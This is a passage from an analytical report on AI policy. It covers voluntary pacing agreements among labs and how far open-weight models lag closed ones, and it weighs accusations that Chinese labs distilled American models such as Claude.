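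These pauses are hard to attribute to a comfortable lead. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's best public model second to Anthropic's in November, although OpenAI may have had stronger internal models. The September pause followed a specific containment failure and lasted eleven days, so a rival could have gained at most eleven days. A lab could accept that loss with only a short lead, or none. A six-month pause would better test whether a lead matters, but no leading lab appears to have tried one.

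Many critics think Anthropic is doing the opposite. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February change of policy. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and most of them cannot see how Anthropic makes its decisions. The signatures are evidence of widespread distrust of the company's account of itself, but they are weaker evidence about its speed than METR's measurements.

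The public record therefore contains no clear case of a lab slowing its frontier research because it was ahead. The record is short because labs have only recently had models they consider dangerous enough to justify slowing down. But people who defend withholding because they expect the leader to use the time well are still relying mostly on a promise.

### Limits that do not depend on a lead

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that the heads of several other American AI companies soon voiced support. If labs could agree on a limit, none would need a long lead to slow down.

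On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent committee of its board. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

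Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speed as before. The accord might still reduce the danger if it leads labs to do more safety work. In the model, raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power lowers the risk from 75 to about 54 per cent. The risk would fall further, but the labs respond to the extra safety by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. The model may exaggerate this response, because its labs gain nothing from serving customers. Some response of this kind is plausible, though, because people often take more risks when they feel safer.

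On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that a limit based on perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A lab could then stay within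 the limit while its models became far more powerful.

These objections seem sound, though a leader would have reason to look for objections anyway. Under a ceiling on capability, a lab seven months ahead would have to wait about seven months while its rivals caught up, so the longer its lead, the more it loses by agreeing. A limit on the pace of research is easier for a leader to accept, because everyone slows together and the gap stays roughly the same.

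*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a limit that relies less on tests of finished models. States would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and let other countries check that they comply. Barnett argues that a state which slows down alone risks falling behind, so lasting restraint of almost any kind requires this sort of verification. The limit would have to fall over time, because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. Estimates of that reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, so the states would also need to restrict some AI research.

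| | What it limits | Who must comply | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No limit on speed or capability | Six companies, voluntarily | Outside auditors, with no duty to publish results |
| OpenAI's proposal | How far AI may exceed human ability | Labs that agree | A shared measure, perhaps perplexity |
| Common rule in Gan | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Every lab | Not part of the model |
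| Training limit in Barnett | Computing power used in a training run | States and the labs within them | Monitored data centres and inspections |

Any limit on capability or research would require labs to show outsiders what they are doing before releasing a model. METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests that a lab can allow such scrutiny without stopping work, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would want to see the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

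## How quickly do developers without access catch up?

A restriction can delay outsiders only until they have a model as good as the one the lab refused them. The catch-up lag is the time between one developer reaching a capability and another matching it. Recent estimates of this lag for the best open-weight models range from about two to ten months. Much of that range comes from differences in what people measure and how they calculate the lag.

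### Measuring the lag

To measure the lag, researchers take a model's score on a test, find the first earlier model that scored at least as well, and count the time between the two. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scores 337. Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, so the best of them was 93 days, or about three months, behind the best public closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scores 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days, or about six months, earlier.

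Moonshot was already selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Counting from that date, the model lagged Fable 5.1 by only 52 days. That is the right figure for a start-up that just wanted to use the model, but one that wanted to modify it had to wait for the weights.

The measured lag can depend more on which test is used than on which date is chosen. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, with several closed models, including Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular hacking skill, the two performed about equally well, a lag of four months. AISI also had them attack a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps and would take a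 human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so the lag on this test was nearly seven months. Using a general index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and puts the lag at 3.4 months.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. If long plans were the problem, the seven-month figure may be a better guide to AI research, where a project can run for weeks.

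The estimated lag also depends on what counts as a match. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. The average lag was four months. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months. The first rule is lenient because it counts a model as level even when it is probably somewhat worse, but the second will sometimes miss a real tie.

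### Is the lag shrinking?

Epoch AI's latest estimate for cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), covers GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Anthropic's researchers reported a shorter gap for the same model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) noted that models with abilities similar to Claude Mythos Preview's had arrived about five months after Anthropic announced it. They looked at one ability, building a complete working attack without human help, whereas Barry compared scores on a whole index.

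The table puts these figures beside earlier ones for the best open-weight models.

| Period or date | Source | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months |
| January to September 2025 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
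| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 3 months |

The general lag has stayed at three or four months, while the cybersecurity lag measured by AISI has shortened. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That is longer than the lag for open-weight models over roughly the same period, presumably in part because Meta's Llama models were open-weight and American.

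In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) see a much clearer trend. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own tests, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era. They conclude that this time halves with each era. It was 8.5 months in the second era, when models learned to reason at length. In the third, when models began to work as agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

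Three eras are not much to base a trend on, and the result for the last one depends on the starting model. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. That is 71 per cent of 8.5 months, well short of a halving.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. On the index Raschka used, Fable 5 scored 323 in June, Fable 5.1 scored about 337 in September, and Fable 5.2 scored 368 in November. Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore 31 points behind Fable 5.2, more than twice what the best public score gained between June and September. METR has found that the length of task recent models can handle doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, a model three months behind can handle tasks about 60 per cent as long as the leading model can, and a model six and a half months behind can handle tasks about a third as long.

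### The lag between closed labs

Leading closed labs tend to be closer to each other, by the same look-back calculation on Epoch AI's scores. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 with a score of 156.2, which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed eight weeks earlier. Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April, scored just below what Anthropic and OpenAI had both reached on 5 February, so Meta was about nine weeks behind. In late 2025, OpenAI took 23 days to pass Gemini 3 Pro. The score differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, so some of the lags may be zero.

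The labs' models were still close in capability in October. Willison reported that Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, was clearly ahead. A large closed rival that loses Anthropic's research help therefore has its own model that is about as good, or will have one within a couple of months.

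However, an index can miss a lead in the work that matters most here. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Epoch AI's index put it very slightly below GPT-5, which had come out 109 days before. Yet according to Cloutier and colleagues, most experts date the start of the agentic era to Opus 4.5 because it was so reliable. Someone using only the index would have placed Anthropic more than three months behind in the same month that many programmers thought it had moved ahead.

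### What release dates and scores leave out

All these lags measure the time between public releases, but a lab can use a model before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues say that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. They estimate 114 days for Fable 5, assuming that Anthropic finished training the underlying model in mid-February. Suppose a leader releases a model 114 days after training it, and a follower releases an equally capable one 30 days after training it. If the public lag is 64 days, the follower finished training 148 days after the leader. Outsiders cannot calculate a lag for a model that the leader has not released, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

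Tuning models to well-known tests also makes the lag look shorter. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise public scores. One test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* involves reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, which few developers are likely to have trained for. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on it in September 2026. AISI, however, probably overstates the lag slightly, because it did not adjust its setup to get the best from open-weight models.

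Tests disagree on how quickly outsiders matched Fable 5. In August, Cloutier and colleagues acknowledged that Kimi K3, Moonshot's model from July, scored higher than Fable 5 on their tests about ten weeks after Fable 5's release, though they still preferred Fable for their daily work. On the index Raschka used, Kimi K3 never reached Fable 5's score, and K3.1 Pro passed it 148 days after Fable 5 came out. AISI's latest tests roughly support the longer figure. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported equal performance on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 has the same parameters as Fable 5, so outsiders could download a match for the restricted model, at least at hacking, within five months.

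Even a perfect measure of the lag would not show how fast a follower could advance alone. If a leader tries ten ideas for a month each and only the last one works, a follower that sees the result can skip the nine failures and perhaps reproduce the success in two months. The follower can stay two months behind for years, but if the leader stopped, it would have to search for the next idea itself, which might also take ten months. Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Epoch AI found that every model to lead its index since 2023 came from the United States.

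Followers also produce original ideas. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to original changes in its architecture and training method, and DeepSeek found new ways to save computing power. But a short lag is weak evidence that a follower is about to take the lead. It is also a poor measure of the restriction's effect, because weaker research help could considerably slow an outsider's search for new ideas while barely affecting how fast it reproduces a visible success.

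### Why followers catch up

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 illustrate several of the reasons. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It had trained the model to reason at length before answering, but did not publish the method and showed users only summaries of the reasoning. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons in a similar way, on 20 January 2025, 130 days later by Raschka's count. Ege Erdil, in an analysis listed among Epoch AI's publications, judged that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

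Cloutier and colleagues found that catching up took longer. On their tests, R1 still trailed by 12.1 points, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. By then OpenAI had released o3, which scores five points above the updated R1 on Epoch AI's index.

Rivals learned from o1's success that this kind of training worked, which is very useful knowledge for a lab deciding how to use its chips. They also had earlier clues, since OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and had hired Noam Brown, a researcher known for work on AI that plans ahead. Cloutier and colleagues say that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on giving models more time to think. A rival could therefore have begun work before o1 came out, so the 130 days may understate how long DeepSeek needed.

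Researchers who change employers bring knowledge of which experiments failed, which published papers rarely mention. Several of Meta's language-model researchers left to found the French company Mistral, which released Mixtral in December 2023. Cloutier and colleagues credit Mixtral with moving open models towards GPT-4's level.

Better algorithms and cheaper computing power help followers that have far fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now known as Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power and waits for better methods to make up the difference. Then

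years to catch up = log(10) / log(yearly gain in efficiency)

Estimates of that gain range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, a range Barnett's proposal for a training limit had to allow for. At threefold, the follower needs about 25 months to catch up, and at sixtyfold about seven. If its computing power also doubles each year, the times fall to roughly 15 months and six months. Lags of three or four months are shorter than any of these, so followers must be getting something more, such as knowledge of what works or the leader's outputs to learn from. The leader also doesn't spend all its computing power on the training run that a follower has to match.

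A follower can sometimes match an earlier model with far less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher 202 days later, with about 1/86 as many operations. The Grok figure is speculative, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently. GPT-5 took roughly 11 times as much computing power as Kimi K2.5 and scored about two points higher.

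Much recent progress has also come from cheaper stages of development. Shayne Longpre of MIT told Fast Company Middle East that companies now improve existing systems with reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or more thinking time. A follower can apply the same methods to a model it already has, without repeating the most expensive stage of training. But Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training models directly on user feedback, which a developer with few users can't easily do.

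It matters that outsiders have several routes to the same capability. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the time until someone has an adequate substitute for a withheld model. Each route has a rate, which is one divided by the average time it takes, and if the routes are independent the rates add up. Suppose a start-up would need 12 months on average to build a substitute itself, or could wait six months on average for somebody else to release one. With both routes open, the average wait is

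1 / (1/12 + 1/6) = 4 months

If the restriction makes the start-up's research 11 per cent slower, the average wait rises from 4 months to 4.15, or by about five days. If the start-up's only route were to build the model itself, the wait would rise by six weeks. If the restriction also slows the other developer by 11 per cent, the wait rises by about 15 days. Withholding research help therefore delays outsiders most when every developer that might release a substitute depends on that help.

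### Has the lag changed since June 2026?

None of these series shows a lasting increase since Anthropic imposed the restriction. On the index Raschka used, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Ergo was 175 days behind at its release in December, but it was not the best open-weight model. In cybersecurity, AISI says the four-to-seven-month gap it measured in July has "broadly held". Epoch AI's last general estimate dates from May.

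*国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes, from the Chinese side, how the gap widened temporarily in the autumn. For more than two months after Kimi K3, Chinese developers released fast, cheap models but no new flagships, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released stronger ones. The best closed model was 12 points ahead of the best open-weight one on the Intelligence Index until K3.1 Pro cut the gap to three points in October. By early December, after further closed releases, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind again, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Whether outsiders seem to have fallen behind or nearly caught up since June therefore depends on whether the comparison ends in early or late October.

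The effect of the restriction is probably too small to see against swings like these. If the limits affect a fifth of outsiders' work, a plausible loss of 2 to 5 per cent of their research speed would put them four to nine days behind after six months. A team confined to the fallback could plausibly lose up to 25 per cent, a delay of about six weeks. Even that would be hard to distinguish from variation in the timing of one or two releases.

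There has also been little time for an effect to appear. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so it must have done most of the work on it before 9 June. K3.1 Pro is one of the few flagships that a developer could have built largely under the restriction, and there is no way to know how good it would have been with Fable 5's help.

Other things changed at the same time. Leading American labs strengthened their defences against distillation, and 佘 notes that many people blamed those defences for the Chinese lull. Anthropic replaced the fallback model with a better one, which would have reduced any effect of its own restriction. The frontier also sped up, so a follower working at its old pace would have dropped further behind even without the restriction.

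A better test would compare developers that relied heavily on Claude for AI research before June with similar ones that used other models. If the restriction matters, the first group should have slowed relative to the second. Anthropic could at least identify the two groups from its own records, but it does not appear to have published such a comparison.

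## How much catching up depends on copying the leaders' models?

The best open-weight models stay only three or four months behind the closed ones, although most of their developers have far less computing power. American officials and AI companies think much of this is due to distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If they are right, withholding research help does little to slow followers, because a lab that copies abilities has less to discover for itself. It would slow them more if their progress came mainly from their own research.

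DeepSeek showed how distillation works when it released R1 in January 2025. According to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026), the company had R1, the teacher, write about 800,000 worked solutions, including false starts and corrections, and kept the ones that were correct and readable. It then fine-tuned the students, smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta, to predict these solutions piece by piece.

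Distillation once had a stricter meaning. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* explains that in classic distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities its teacher gives to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal those probabilities, so rivals have to train on the text alone. These companies also tend to hide a model's full reasoning and show users a summary, partly because the full reasoning is so useful to rivals.

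Distillation appears to take far less chip time than training from scratch, but it normally starts with a model that somebody has already pretrained. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) estimates that training a model with 8 billion parameters from scratch takes 1.2 million hours of chip time, compared with about 622 hours for a distilled one. A developer at the front of the open-weight field has to pretrain the starting model itself. Moonshot would have had to pretrain Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, however much of Claude's text it had.

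### What students learn

*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested how much a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, gains from solutions written by three commercial models. The table gives its scores on school-level word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH).

| What the student trained on | School problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
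| Gemini 3 Flash Preview's solutions | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's solutions | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's solutions | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On the school problems, nearly all of the student's gain came from seeing the reasoning. On the competition problems, seeing the reasoning added only one to five points to the gain from answers alone. A model this small may be unable to do competition mathematics, so a large lab could gain more from the same data. The student also learned from summaries of the reasoning, though less than from the full text. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes copying less effective but doesn't prevent it.

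Narrow skills transfer especially well. In *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student model learned from five frontier models to predict which parts of a text attract readers' attention, and did about as well as the best of them. An earlier, weaker student had done worse, and tripling the training data for a simple baseline made almost no difference. The improvement came from using a more capable student, which suggests that the capability of a lab's own model limits how much the lab can gain from copying someone else's.

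Style transfers so easily that it reveals little about how much a lab has copied. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes fine-tuning open models on answers to 1,000 everyday questions from teachers such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The students often began to call themselves GPT or Claude, even though the researchers had removed every answer that named a model or a company. Such slips are therefore weak evidence of large-scale distillation, although people tend to treat them as proof. A thousand answers would be a tiny dataset for teaching a model to reason. A leading open dataset for that purpose had 1.2 million prompts in 2025, according to RLHF Book.

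Anthropic reports stronger effects from its own experiments. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), the company said that distillation significantly improves coding, data analysis and reasoning, even with fewer exchanges (each a request and its answer) than rivals had collected from Claude. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. If so, general reasoning carries over as well as narrow skills. Anthropic gave no figures for these gains, so they are hard to compare with the results of the public experiments.

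### Copying a model and being helped by it

A lab that distils Claude trains its own model on Claude's answers. This spreads abilities that already exist, because the model gets better at whatever the answers demonstrate. A lab can also use Claude as a research assistant to speed up its search for new abilities. Its staff then use the answers directly, and once Claude has found a bug in a training script, for example, they don't need to keep the text.

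A company can block research help and copying separately. A rival can still collect a million solved mathematics problems from a model that refuses questions about distributed training, and an engineer can still ask why a training run failed if the company stops only mass collection. Anthropic blocks both on Fable 5, with a separate safeguard for each, according to the launch documents that Interconnects quoted.

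Some uses of Claude partly copy the model and partly do engineers' work. According to Anthropic, Zhipu had Claude grade its models' outputs, filter its training data, and write practice tasks with tests. The grades pass some of Claude's judgement on to Zhipu's models, but writing the tasks is work that Zhipu's engineers would otherwise have done. Other uses are more clearly help with research and engineering. Alibaba used Claude to help build its systems for developing models and to advance its research on model architecture. SenseTime used it to write the software for its distillation project and to run the training.

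The research restriction probably did nothing to prevent this copying, because the campaigns that Anthropic described mostly used its Opus models, and in the summer of 2026 the restriction covered only Fable. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but a Chinese lab that evaded that ban could have got the same help from Opus with its training code as any American start-up.

### The accusations and the replies

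On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the US House committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models, and that DeepSeek was disguising its access in new ways. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

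Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September figures are much higher.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July |
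| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No new count | |
| Zhipu | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

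These figures come from a company that competes with the accused and wants governments to act against them. Nobody has independently verified the earlier counts, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report by the think tank SCSP that is itself sympathetic to the American labs.

Even if the figures are accurate, some of the exchanges they count may not have become training examples. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges but doesn't say how many it trained on. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. But the counts leave out conversations that labs bought from resellers. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated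 distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers these purchases much harder to stop than direct collection.

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not commented on the June accusation when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered it in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They quoted Tian Feng, the former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry. Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime too. Martindale reports that in September China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain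 Chinese models.

In July the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record (the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). His count leaves out Fable 5's first days on sale in June, before the American government suspended it. But even counting from 9 June, Moonshot had less than six weeks, and Fable 5 was unavailable for much of that time.

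Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, also denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its new architecture. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reports Moonshot's claim that the changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI by then, attacked K3 for undermining frontier labs' profits but agreed that distillation could not explain its performance. His view is more persuasive than Moonshot's denial because he had no reason to defend the company. Other researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, said that the government had produced no evidence for its claims.

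Three American agencies repeated the claim in September, stating in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns that Moonshot had used significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train K3 (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). Anthropic's report from the same month doesn't support this. The only distillation case involving Fable that it mentions is an attempt by Zhipu. The agencies may have had other evidence, but the timing makes it unlikely that Moonshot used Fable data for more than some late fine-tuning.

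### The dispute over how much copying matters

The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how Chinese companies develop AI, and inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That inference is weak, because a lab may collect a lot of data that helps only a little. It is also puzzling that they list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, since OpenAI released GPT-5 about seven months after R1. At most it could have helped with later versions.

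Other accusers have been more cautious. Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. According to ASIS's *Distillation AI Systems*, Kratsios warned in an April memo that distilled products could appear comparable on "select benchmarks", which is a weaker claim than saying they are equally good overall.

Nathan Lambert thinks copying helps mainly at the start of fine-tuning. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he explains that developers use a stronger model's reasoning at that stage, especially when they move into a subject where their own model is weak. They then have to produce and filter more data and do a lot of reinforcement learning. As that later work has grown, the copied data has accounted for less and less of the final performance. Lambert also thinks Fable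 5 came too late to have been used to train Kimi K3.

Reinforcement learning is harder to copy because a model has to learn from its own attempts. For example, a student model learning to solve programming problems tries each one many times, a program tests the results, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Claude's solutions can show the student model how to begin, but they can't replace the attempts, which take most of the computing power. Lambert argued in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Chinese labs' published research shows they are very good at reinforcement learning.

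Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that Chinese labs could manage without copying from American models. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, which worked, though the result was less efficient and somewhat odd. Labs could also hire Chinese experts to write solutions, as American labs hire experts at home. Beren suspects that they copy from models instead because it is much cheaper and easier.

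This is good evidence that followers could manage without copying, but it doesn't show that they would be as fast. Reinforcement learning without good examples to start from uses more computing power, which many followers lack. Interconnects makes the related point that access to someone else's model is a way to get more computing power without buying chips. Losing access to the leaders' models could therefore delay poor labs much more than rich ones.

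Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts this split. It argues that independent Chinese labs distil because they lack data, while large technology companies have plenty of their own, so blocking distillation would mostly hurt the independents, and only temporarily. But the biggest distillation campaign Anthropic has reported was Alibaba's. Either large companies need copied data more than the article suggests, or the data is so cheap that even labs with little need for it collect it.

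Lambert's view of the scale also needs updating. In February he dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible for training, which was reasonable at the time. The September figure is 80 times larger and covers only two weeks. He took the figures for Moonshot and MiniMax more seriously. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that the two had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used about 20 billion for fine-tuning. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 75 times as many as Olmo 3 used for fine-tuning. Alibaba surely couldn't use all of that well, but it was doing more than experimenting.

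More data from a better teacher doesn't always help. Lambert says the developers of open reasoning datasets have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model often works better. In some cases a teacher has made the student worse. But MiniMax seems to have wanted the newest teacher. Anthropic saw it redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release.

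Zhipu's recent work is the closest thing to a test of whether a follower can match a model it hasn't copied. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which the public can use. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but gave up when the safeguards got in the way. Yet within about five months, its GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. So Zhipu did not need to copy the leading model, but it did get help from others. Anthropic says Zhipu turned to another American lab's top model for the same skills and used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the answers.

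SCSP concludes that the test scores of American and Chinese models can't separate a lab's own progress from what it copied. In its reading of Epoch AI's index, the gap between the two countries' best models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to nine by November. The agencies say more Chinese companies began distilling between January and November. If copying were the main cause of catching up, one might expect the gap to have kept shrinking, but the American labs may also have sped up.

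Analysts also disagree about whether copying can take a lab into the lead. Epoch AI argues that a lab with little computing power can overtake the frontier only through its own innovations, because replicating others' ideas or using their models leaves it behind them. Lambert's counterexample is Claude Sonnet, which at one point was better than the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to distillation from Opus. A distilled model can evidently surpass the model it learned from if its developer adds enough improvements. However, Anthropic owned both models and could train on whatever it liked.

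### Blocking research help when followers can copy

Suppose a follower makes twelve months of progress in a year, partly by copying the leader's models and partly through its own research. The table shows how many months short of that the follower would fall, using invented figures for the share that comes from copying. In the middle columns, the leader blocks research help, which slows the follower's own research by 3 or 11 per cent. In the last column, the leader instead stops all copying, and the follower makes up half of the loss with other data.

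| Share of progress from copying | No research help, 3% slower | No research help, 11% slower | No copying, half replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 days | 32 days | 37 days |
| 50% | 5 days | 20 days | 91 days |
| 80% | 2 days | 8 days | 146 days |

If copying is the core of the Chinese labs' strategy, blocking their research requests delays them by about a week at most, and a company that wants to slow them should focus on preventing distillation. But if copying supplies only a fifth of their progress, a severe loss of research help delays them about as much as losing access to the models they copy.

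Nobody has measured how much of catching up comes from copying. Lambert's and Beren's accounts suggest that the share is well below half for a lab like Moonshot, which pretrains its own models and does its own reinforcement learning. It is probably higher when a lab is adding a new ability, such as agentic coding in early 2026, and then falls as more models with that ability become available to copy. Labs can also copy open models and models from outside the United States. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*.

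The table probably understates the value of research help, because copying also takes research. A lab has to choose the prompts, filter the answers and work out why a new teacher model has made its own model worse. Reinforcement learning also needs thousands of practice tasks with reliable tests. Beren counts building these among the hard problems that labs must solve for themselves, but Anthropic's report shows Alibaba and Zhipu using Claude for this work. The more reinforcement learning matters, the more a follower could lose from a block on research help, provided the block covers the models the follower uses.

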